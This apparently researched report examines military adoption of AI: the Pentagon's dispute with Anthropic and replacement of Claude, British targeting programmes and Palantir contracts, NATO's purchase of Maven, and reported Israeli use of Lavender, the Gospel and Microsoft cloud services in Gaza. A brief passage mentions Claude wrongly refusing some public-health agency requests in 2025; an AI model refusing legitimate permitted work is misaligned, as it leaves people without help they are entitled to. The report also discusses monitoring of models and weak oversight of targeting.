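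The courts also disagreed about motive. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when contract talks broke down. Lin noted that the talks had continued until 4 March, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement was also Anthropic's final refusal, so the timing fits both explanations. Michael's memo is better evidence, because he wrote in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Criticism therefore probably played some part, although Hegseth might have acted without it.

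The laws differ, so both rulings can stand, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing.

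### Why the Pentagon could not simply switch

An ordinary business can often change language models by editing a few settings. According to CSIS, Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work.

A supplier first needs clearance to support secret projects. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour before anyone approves it for operations. They repeat the tests for each new version, because developers replace the whole language model instead of patching it.

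Meanwhile, staff build on the model they already have. Suppose a headquarters has made 50 assistants for summarising reports, and its staff adjusted the instructions for each one until Claude gave usable answers. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to test all 50 again. Palantir says its software works with many models. This makes a new model easier to connect, but the model still needs approval and the assistants still need retesting. The first approved model therefore has a large advantage, which grows with every tool staff build on it.

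The Pentagon's use of Claude in the Iran strikes did not violate the president's order, which allowed six months for removing it. It does suggest that officials thought removing the model at the start of a war was more dangerous than keeping it. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during operations. He could reply that the danger came from future versions, since an installed copy cannot change. But then it's unclear why Hegseth was in such a hurry that he skipped the advance notice the 2018 law normally requires.

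By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The 180 days had run out at the start of September, so the move was slightly late. Lin's injunction in March may be one reason. After it, the government allowed staff and contractors to keep using Claude (Sentinel Colorado).

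Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He had a stake in the answer and cited no test results on accuracy. Maven's switch was quicker than the slowest approvals in Carroll's evidence, which took up to three years. The testers may have been unusually efficient or may have checked less.

Michael called the reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. He is surely right, because a supplier can also go bankrupt or fall behind its competitors. But using several models requires more testing. If the Pentagon used four models and each had a new version every three months, testers would face 16 evaluations a year. Kane and Chaudhry found that evaluation staff had not grown to match the number of suppliers.

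### Whether a supplier's usage policy works as a check

Anthropic's usage policy was a weak check on what the military did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it as "a purely contractual limit". The version of Claude for national security users has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach of the policy only if someone told it.

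The policy also left most of the targeting cycle unrestricted. An analyst who approves a target after reading Claude's summary for ten seconds is not using an autonomous weapon, because a person approved the target. So even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, it could have used Claude to speed up strikes on Iran with very little human consideration.

Restrictions that a developer trains into a model are harder to ignore, since the model can refuse a request whether or not anyone is watching, but they are also cruder. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A mistaken refusal during an attack could lead to deaths, so the Pentagon has good reason to test for one. An any-lawful-use term does not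 remove this risk, because the supplier that signs it still trains the model.

Hegseth argues that the president and the public should decide how the military fights, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because a supplier with large sales in China could forbid the use of its model to plan the defence of Taiwan, and voters could not remove its executives.

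The best reply to the democratic objection is that a contract term is not a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That reply was weak while the Pentagon relied on Claude alone on its classified networks, because Anthropic's limits could have worked much like a veto for months. It became much stronger once other models were in place.

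Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers don't. An aircraft manufacturer states a maximum load, and nobody sees that as interfering with military command. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons is also about a product's limits, and the Pentagon could test it. His argument about surveillance is largely about what the law should forbid, which Congress has a much better claim to decide than a company does. However, a contract term allowing any lawful use does not by itself bring that question before Congress. Until legislators or judges act, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret.

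Without limits set by the supplier, the remaining checks are the law, the department's own rules and testers, Congress and the courts. Some of these should work better than a usage policy, because investigators can demand logs that Anthropic never saw. But Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules, and the office for responsible AI was badly understaffed in February.

Other suppliers' contracts may contain some safeguards. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, and Amodei reportedly told his employees that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, and outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue for.

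The designation may weaken oversight more than the loss of the two limits does. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". That risk gives a supplier a reason to stay quiet if it finds that its model is bad at a task the Pentagon wants done, and the supplier may be the first to know. The majority answers that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke out. But Anthropic refused partly because it thought Claude unfit for one of the uses, so a cautious company might not rely on that distinction.

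## The United Kingdom and NATO: starting in the back office and buying a finished system

The Pentagon spent nearly a decade developing Maven, but its allies can adopt AI more quickly. They can start with office software and move towards front-line uses as staff gain confidence, or they can buy a targeting system that another military already uses. The United Kingdom has done some of both, and NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025.

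### Does confidence carry over from documents to targets?

At an Alan Turing Institute event in mid-March 2025, retired British major general Rupert Jones advised the armed forces to use AI in the back office first, gain confidence there, and only then try harder uses such as autonomous weapons. "Build an AI baseline you can grow from," he said, according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. He also expected office automation to free up money for the front line, and warned that AI would help commanders only if the ministry improved its data.

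Some of what staff learn in an office is useful elsewhere. They learn how to write a contract for software that keeps changing, which records are out of date, and what fabricated output from a model looks like. A headquarters probably shouldn't use software on its target files if it can't keep its personnel files accurate.

Confidence in a tool's accuracy at back-office work may not be justified in targeting. Suppose one tool sorts invoices correctly 99 percent of the time, and another is just as accurate at telling rocket launchers from other objects. If the targeting tool examines 1,000 objects and ten are launchers, it will find about ten launchers but also wrongly flag about ten of the other 990 objects. About half of its alerts will be wrong because launchers are rare. An enemy will also try to fool it with decoys, which is seldom a problem with invoices.

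Office mistakes are also easier to notice, because a supplier who receives the wrong payment will complain. After a strike on the wrong building, the people best placed to point out the mistake may be dead. So a targeting staff that misses its errors may build up as good a record as an office that finds and fixes its own.

Habits carry over from back-office work to targeting more easily than anything else. Someone who has approved 500 sound summaries has learned that checking rarely finds errors, and may check a target file less carefully as a result.

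### Schwarz's objection and Dear's duty to delegate

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, agreed on the same panel that AI was most useful in the back office, but her reason was that she thought it wasn't good enough for lethal uses. Models have improved a great deal since then, but her main argument doesn't depend on their quality. She said that armed forces promise human control at every point, but that the whole purpose of these systems is to move people "further out of the loop". With less time to form their own picture of a situation, people are more likely to trust the machine, a tendency called automation bias.

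Jones had praised office AI in similar terms, saying it "takes humans out of the loop, frees up money".

Schwarz's argument works only if the software takes over judgement as well as fetching and copying. Software that only finds relevant reports gives a person more to judge with, so her claim does not hold for every system. It fits much better where commanders measure success by speed. Once software does the collecting, checking is the main step left to shorten. Better models could make this worse, because a reviewer who finds an error in one file in a thousand, rather than one in ten, will probably stop looking.

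Keith Dear, then a managing director at Fujitsu, argued nearly the opposite. He said armed forces could test a machine, as they test a soldier, on the requirements of the law of armed conflict, including positive identification and proportionality. If the machine did better, Computer Weekly quotes him as saying, "it becomes unethical not to delegate authority" to it.

If software reliably mistook fewer civilians for fighters than people do, refusing to use it would cost lives, so the argument deserves a serious answer. But its premises are harder to meet than Dear suggested:

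- **Every requirement needs a test with known answers.** Testers can build one for identification from images whose contents they know. They can't do the same for proportionality, because informed lawyers may disagree about whether two expected civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of one radar. A test would measure agreement with whoever marked it.
- **The test must count the right errors.** Dear spoke of a machine with a "lower false negative" rate than people. A false negative normally means a missed target, and software that labels everything a target never misses one. Civilians depend on the rate of false positives. He may have used the term loosely.
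- **The machine must beat a person who has the machine's help.** Beating an unaided person is a reason to use the software, but not to remove the person.

Dear compared future warfare to stock trading, which people largely leave to computers because of its speed. Unlike some mistaken trades, a strike cannot be undone afterwards. His argument works best for shooting down incoming missiles, where seconds matter and few civilians are at risk. Even in that role, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

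### What British policy requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which officials call JSP 936, sets out the British rules. It covers decision support, image recognition and language models in personnel work. It exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if "the risk associated with the resulting material is low", but users remain responsible for checking the output. When the context of use changes, staff must re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable.

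On paper, this deals with the weakness in Jones's advice, because a tool's good record with memos does not authorise anyone to use it on target files. But someone still has to notice when the material is no longer low-risk, and that will often be the user, working with a tool that nobody was initially required to assess.

Teams rate each use of AI on a five-level scale of ethical risk. The organisation running the project can approve uses rated at the lowest two levels. Uses rated "major" go to department-wide bodies, and those rated "severe" or "critical" go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention.

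The rating measures the risk that would remain if the safeguards were "in place and working as intended". This is a problem when the safeguard is a person. Suppose a tool that ranks targets is dangerous unless an officer checks every recommendation. The team lists the officer as a safeguard, assumes that the checks work, and rates the remaining risk "moderate", so the project may never reach a department-wide body. But before approving the tool, someone should find out whether an officer can properly check 40 recommendations a day.

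The Ministry of Defence called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. A year later, its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen defence organisations had each nominated a senior officer for it, but all reported a shortage of qualified staff. Officials also wrote that AI technologies "can no longer be treated as experimental" and that the ministry should manage them like any other technology.

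This is an announced policy of normalisation. It is sensible for a tool that drafts leave letters, but for a targeting tool it is safe only if the ordinary checks can catch AI's particular faults. The Ministry of Defence gave no figures for systems, risk ratings or incidents that would let outsiders judge whether they can. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the policy, including how evidence is handled and how people and AI interact.

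Buying has meanwhile become much faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month route for software and AI that opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. The ministry is also piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic conditions before purchase. CSIS found that the policy's requirement for monitoring after delivery had not yet been turned into concrete contract terms, so a supplier could meet its contract even if its model gets worse in service.

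### The digital targeting web and Asgard

Britain's largest effort in this area is the digital targeting web, which the government announced in its 2025 defence review with £1 billion of funding. It will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. In one example from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and software matches it to the best nearby weapon. POST's other example is an attack by enemy drones. Neither example involves a building with unknown people inside, the kind of target that takes longest to check.

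The review promised a first version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. It will be hard to tell whether the ministry has kept that promise. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the web is neither a project nor a programme, and so has no end state or discrete outcomes. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that full implementation had no target date (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2025). The following month he said that the first version would digitise "selected targeting processes" (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026).

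More is now known about the funding than about the product. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the government added £1.8 billion on 30 June 2026. The government plans to spend at least £17 billion more between 2030 and 2035 on the web and the digital infrastructure beneath it. The UK Commando Force had tested an early version in Norway, and a senior officer promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of 2026. As of early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that it had arrived.

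Asgard, the Army's contribution, has moved faster. Soldiers took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The ministry said decisions that had taken hours now took minutes, according to UK Defence Journal's *British Army unveils lethal ASGARD targeting system*. Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* (2025) reported plans for a test at army corps level. Hundreds of soldiers then used the system in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026.

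The UK government also says Asgard has improved accuracy, but there appears to be no public error rate. The ministry hasn't explained how much of the time saved came from copying data and how much from considering the target. Schwarz's worry applies if officers used to spend, say, 30 minutes of the original three hours asking who was nearby, but not if the process shrank to ten minutes only because nobody had to retype coordinates.

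In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will supply Asgard under a £900 million framework. Their work concentrates on the "Decide" step between sensing a target and attacking it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. The campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry's wording doesn't specify how long a person must look or what that person must see. The group's director also said that faster decisions would "inevitably" kill more civilians. That goes too far, because speed can also leave time to call off an attack. Computer Weekly asked the ministry what it was doing to prevent such deaths and got no response.

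### How Palantir's contracts grew

Britain's dealings with Palantir come closest to testing the move from ordinary data work to operations. An earlier £75 million deal mainly aimed to manage data and make the Ministry of Defence more efficient, although the company also promised "superior military advantage" (ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*). On 18 September 2025 the government signed a partnership with Palantir that openly covered targeting. Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in the UK, and the two sides would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

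Three months later the ministry announced that it would give Palantir a three-year, £240.6 million contract without competition, starting in April 2026. It was already using the software for "live operational decision making". The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), the notice the law required, argued that switching suppliers would mean rebuilding the system, getting it accredited again, retraining staff and disrupting current operations.

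These reasons are plausible, and the Pentagon had similar trouble replacing Claude. But they show only that leaving would be expensive, not that the software is good at targeting. Jones wanted the armed forces to move from one stage to the next because they had gained confidence, but in this case they moved partly because switching would have been expensive.

The public can check little of this. The law gave the ministry 90 days to publish the contract or give a reason for withholding it. The ministry did neither, and an official blamed an "admin error", according to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026).

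The ministry had also asked Palantir and five other members of an industry council how it could buy software faster. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, obtained the results through freedom-of-information requests. Palantir led the review, called "The Need for Speed", which made 35 recommendations, including less paperwork and the expansion of "proven contracts without new competitions". The ministry rejected one of the recommendations outright. Many of them may be good, because British procurement is slow, but Palantir has a £240 million contract and would benefit if the ministry counted it as proven.

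### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, lists intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses. The agency expected Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, to start using it within 30 days. RUSI researcher Noah Sylvia called the pace "insane by defence standards" in the institute's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). There is a good argument for hurrying, because software, he added, normally takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then.

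NATO agreed to buy Palantir's Maven without holding a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* quotes an official who said the system was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". The main advantage of buying a finished system is that other armed forces have already used it for the same job, which is experience that office work cannot provide.

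However, wide use does not establish accuracy, and the latest public test figures are still the American ones from 2024. The 18th Airborne Corps had also spent years learning when to switch an algorithm off, and NATO could not buy that knowledge with the software. The alliance gained some of it by putting two US Army officers in charge of the eight-person team behind the rollout, Task Force Maven, which AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes.

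NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and its joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands were among the first to install Maven. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," a NATO vice admiral told Janes. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's training centre in Norway, reported that its staff learned to use Maven in August 2025 so that they could build it into exercises. By July 2026 NATO was using Maven to track Russian troops, according to a Times report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026).

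Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security accreditation for classified networks. This full approval came 15 months after the purchase, and earlier use presumably relied on narrower permissions. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, quotes the task force's director as saying that NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds the word "technical", which is more precise because the accreditation covers security, not how accurately Maven identifies objects such as tanks.

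NATO does not seem to have published any accuracy tests or legal review of its version of Maven. The duty to review new weapons falls on states, not the alliance, and may not cover decision support. In 2024 a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence, but there is no public sign that Maven has passed it. British policy requires a statement of ethical assurance before the UK uses AI that another country developed. If one exists for Maven, it isn't public. NATO has good reason to keep detection rates secret, since an enemy could use them to work out what to hide, but it could still disclose who tested the system and whether lawyers reviewed it.

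The system that NATO accredited will also keep changing. NATO DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, has chosen companies to develop new AI tools for planning and operations, and the task force's director described Maven as "an open and extensible platform" for such additions. Carroll found that the United States had not settled how large a change must be before someone has to approve a system again, and each tool added to NATO's system raises the same question.

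More allies are now buying Maven for themselves. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed a contract for it. Shared software should make it easier for Polish and NATO staffs to see the same map. It also makes Palantir harder to replace, because switching can mean losing interoperability with allies, one of the drawbacks Britain listed.

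## Israel in Gaza: commercial cloud services, target lists and very short approvals

Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters how long they spent on targets in Gaza, information that Britain and NATO have not published about their own staff. The war there began after a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant from a list that software had produced. The Israeli military denies the most serious claims. Leaked documents show that it also bought large amounts of commercial storage, translation and transcription services of the kind an ordinary office uses.

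### The systems

News reports often treat several separate systems as one. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, distinguishes between Fire Factory, which helped to plan air strikes in 2021; the Gospel, which deals with buildings; and Lavender, which deals with people. A tracking tool and commercial cloud services also matter here.

| System | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
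| The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources, records of movements | Buildings and other sites to consider attacking |
| Lavender | Intelligence about people in Gaza | Disputed: a score for how likely each person is to be a militant, or a set of cross-referenced records |
| Where's Daddy? | Names from target lists, location data | An alert when someone enters their family home |
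| Microsoft Azure and similar services | Calls, messages, documents | Stored files, transcripts, translations, search results |

The best evidence on the Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. In an interview cited in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, he said that in the 2021 war AI helped produce 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where staff had at times produced 50 a year. Hundreds of people worked in the directorate that used the Gospel, and one told the magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Like Hegseth's metrics, this standard rewards output without accounting for wrong targets.

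### What six officers said about Lavender

The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces an investigation that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. The investigation draws on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find people to kill. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high enough scores became potential targets.

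Four of the six officers said the software had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number depended on where staff set the threshold. The number of people attacked must have been much lower, because Israel struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days. The officers also said an internal check had found Lavender wrong about one time in ten.

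The claim about 20 seconds comes from B., who was describing his own work on suspected junior militants. In that time he checked that the person was a man. The expected civilian deaths still had to be examined afterwards, so the 20 seconds covered only the identity check, not the whole approval. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Two officers said the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In the American campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the deputy commander for operations needed special permission for a strike he expected to kill 15 civilians.

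Reporters have not independently confirmed these figures. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but +972 had shared them with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports are not independent. Human Rights Watch (2024) said it had not been possible to document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The officers also disagree about timing. According to the investigation, the military gave blanket approval to rely on Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said staff began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The first officer may have been counting from the approval. If not, at least one of them is wrong about how long the practice lasted, which affects how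 many deaths it could explain.

### The military's account

The military told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack, and said it used no AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. The AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement.

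The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) later published a longer account, which it last updated in October 2026. In this account, the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. The military also says the tools make analysts more accurate, and in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post it claimed, without giving figures, that they had "minimized collateral damage".

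Much of this account concerns what procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be true if commanders waived the procedures or staff ignored them. But the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is a factual claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The military may have stopped using this software, or it may not count ranking as prediction. He also said that people made the final decisions, so the lecture supports the officers' description of the technology but not their claims about the checking.

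The military therefore confirms that both tools exist and that analysts use them. It has not published how often analysts reject the Gospel's suggestions or how long they spend on each. In an earlier statement, quoted by the Northeast Herald, it said the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts are not really checking its suggestions, so readers would also need to know how long the analysts spent and what errors they caught.

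### How the check shrank

If the officers' testimony is right, the review of suspected junior militants shrank in four steps.

1. In earlier wars, the military attacked only senior operatives in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's role, find the address and establish when the person was there. The list held a few dozen names.
2. After 7 October, commanders made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. This meant tens of thousands of people, and officers used Lavender as an aid to find them.
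3. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. Commanders then let officers adopt the list without examining the reasons for a name or the intelligence behind it.
4. The remaining check on identity was whether the person had a man's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake.

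An officer still approved each target after the fourth step, so the arrangement still had a human in the loop.

The third step was the biggest loss, because a sample can show roughly how many names are wrong but not which ones. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes that only a check of each name could have found. B. said that Lavender's most common error happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The voice check could not find most of the mistakes, since these people would all pass because they were male.

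The real error rate may also have been higher than one in ten. B. said staff lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. Suppose 90 percent of the people with the highest scores are militants, but only 60 percent of those in the next band. If staff add an equal number of people from the second band, the list is only 75 percent accurate, and the error rate from the earlier sample no longer applies. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

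*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time that is inherently short, as in a nuclear alert, and time that commanders make short by demanding output. It puts the Gaza reports in the second group and concludes that the practice the officers described breaches the legal duty to take precautions. Arithmetic supports the view that commanders created the time pressure. At 20 seconds a name, 200 analysts could get through 37,000 names in about an hour. If they worked ten hours a day, they could give each name a full hour in under three weeks. The analysts had other work, and establishing that someone is at home is urgent. But whether he belongs to a militant group rarely changes overnight, so staff could have checked that before they started tracking him.

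B. gave the best defence of relying on the list. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger can distort judgement, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender. His argument supports using the software's score, but it doesn't explain why an analyst should not also look at the evidence.

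The sequence resembles Vaughan's account of NASA more than Snook's practical drift. Staff measured an error, commanders accepted it, and officers then relied on that acceptance even when the threshold changed. Snook's drift happens without an order, but these officers described an approval from their superiors. Investigators would need the dated approvals and the results of the sample to confirm this, and neither is public.

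### Permissive rules or software?

Another explanation for the number of civilian deaths is that Israel's leaders loosened the rules on whom and what to bomb, and would have done so even without AI. The military says its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. But some loosening in practice is on the record, unlike the claims about Lavender. On 9 October 2023 the military's spokesman said, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." The air force's chief of staff said the air force no longer fired small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy".

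The timing also supports this explanation. In the first five days Israel struck 2,687 targets, and the military classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 that such attacks aim to pressure Hamas by shocking civilians, while the air force says every target had a legitimate military purpose. Finding a tower block does not require scoring 2.3 million people. By the 14th day, around when commanders reportedly approved reliance on Lavender, officials in Gaza had already counted the bodies of 1,903 children. The Gospel was probably in use by then, so software may have contributed to some of these deaths, but Lavender's blanket approval cannot explain most of them.

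The permitted number of civilian deaths also matters more than Lavender's error rate. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the person targeted and five bystanders, and ten of the targets are civilians whom the software has wrongly marked. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 civilians, but the other 450 would still die in strikes on real militants. B. said that when the military cut the limit from 15 civilians to five, it became "really difficult" to attack, because whole families were often at home. Commanders then raised the limit again.

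The rules alone do not explain the scale of the attacks on homes. Officers who had served in earlier wars said the air force ran out of valuable targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before this war and did not know who they were. Even when commanders permit attacks on 30,000 people, staff need names and addresses to carry them out, and software supplied these much faster than analysts could. The software also made the list easy to lengthen. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

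Permissive rules were probably the main cause of the civilian deaths, especially in the first two weeks, and software made it practical to apply those rules to thousands of junior suspects. Under the earlier rules, the army could not have used most of Lavender's list to strike homes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. That pressure came from commanders, and better software would not have removed it.

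### Office software and the call archive

Most of what the Israeli military bought from Microsoft is also useful in an office. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war. OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter, and the rest included transcription and document analysis.

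The military's monthly use of these services was seven times higher in October 2023 than in the month before the war, and 64 times higher by March 2024. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), put the increase by March at nearly 200 times, using a different baseline from just before the attack. Neither figure shows the absolute amount of use, which could still have been small. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who ran the military's computing centre, confirmed that the military turned to commercial suppliers because its own servers were overwhelmed when the ground invasion began.

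The leaked records don't specify what each unit did with the software. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work. One buyer was the air force unit that manages the database of potential targets. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could cross-check the results with its own targeting systems.

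When transcription software confuses two speakers in a meeting, somebody corrects the minutes, but the same mistake in an intercepted call may bring the wrong man under suspicion. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations. He did not say how many, or whether anyone died as a result.

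+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Three Israeli intelligence sources said staff had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. Cheap storage makes a tool like Lavender easier to build, because scoring almost everyone in Gaza requires data on all of those people. The reporters did not, however, connect the archive to Lavender.

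In May, according to Fortune, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It opened another review after the August report. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of these services for one military unit. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it did so because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and he did not mention air strikes.

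Microsoft reviewed its own business records but not the customer's files, so it confirmed the storage and the AI services but not what the recordings contained or how anyone used them. This limited finding still contradicts the Israeli military's statement after the August report that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. The contradiction is a good reason to give the military's other blanket denials less weight, but it does not show that the claims about Lavender are true.

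Microsoft learned of the problem from outsiders, as Anthropic probably would have. Smith thanked the Guardian, which had worked on the investigation with +972, for information that Microsoft could not get itself. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could switch off services that ran on its own servers. But the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before the cut-off, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The unit therefore probably lost some tools and convenience, but not its archive.

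Cutting off a military customer can also affect uses that few people would object to. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. He has asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings.

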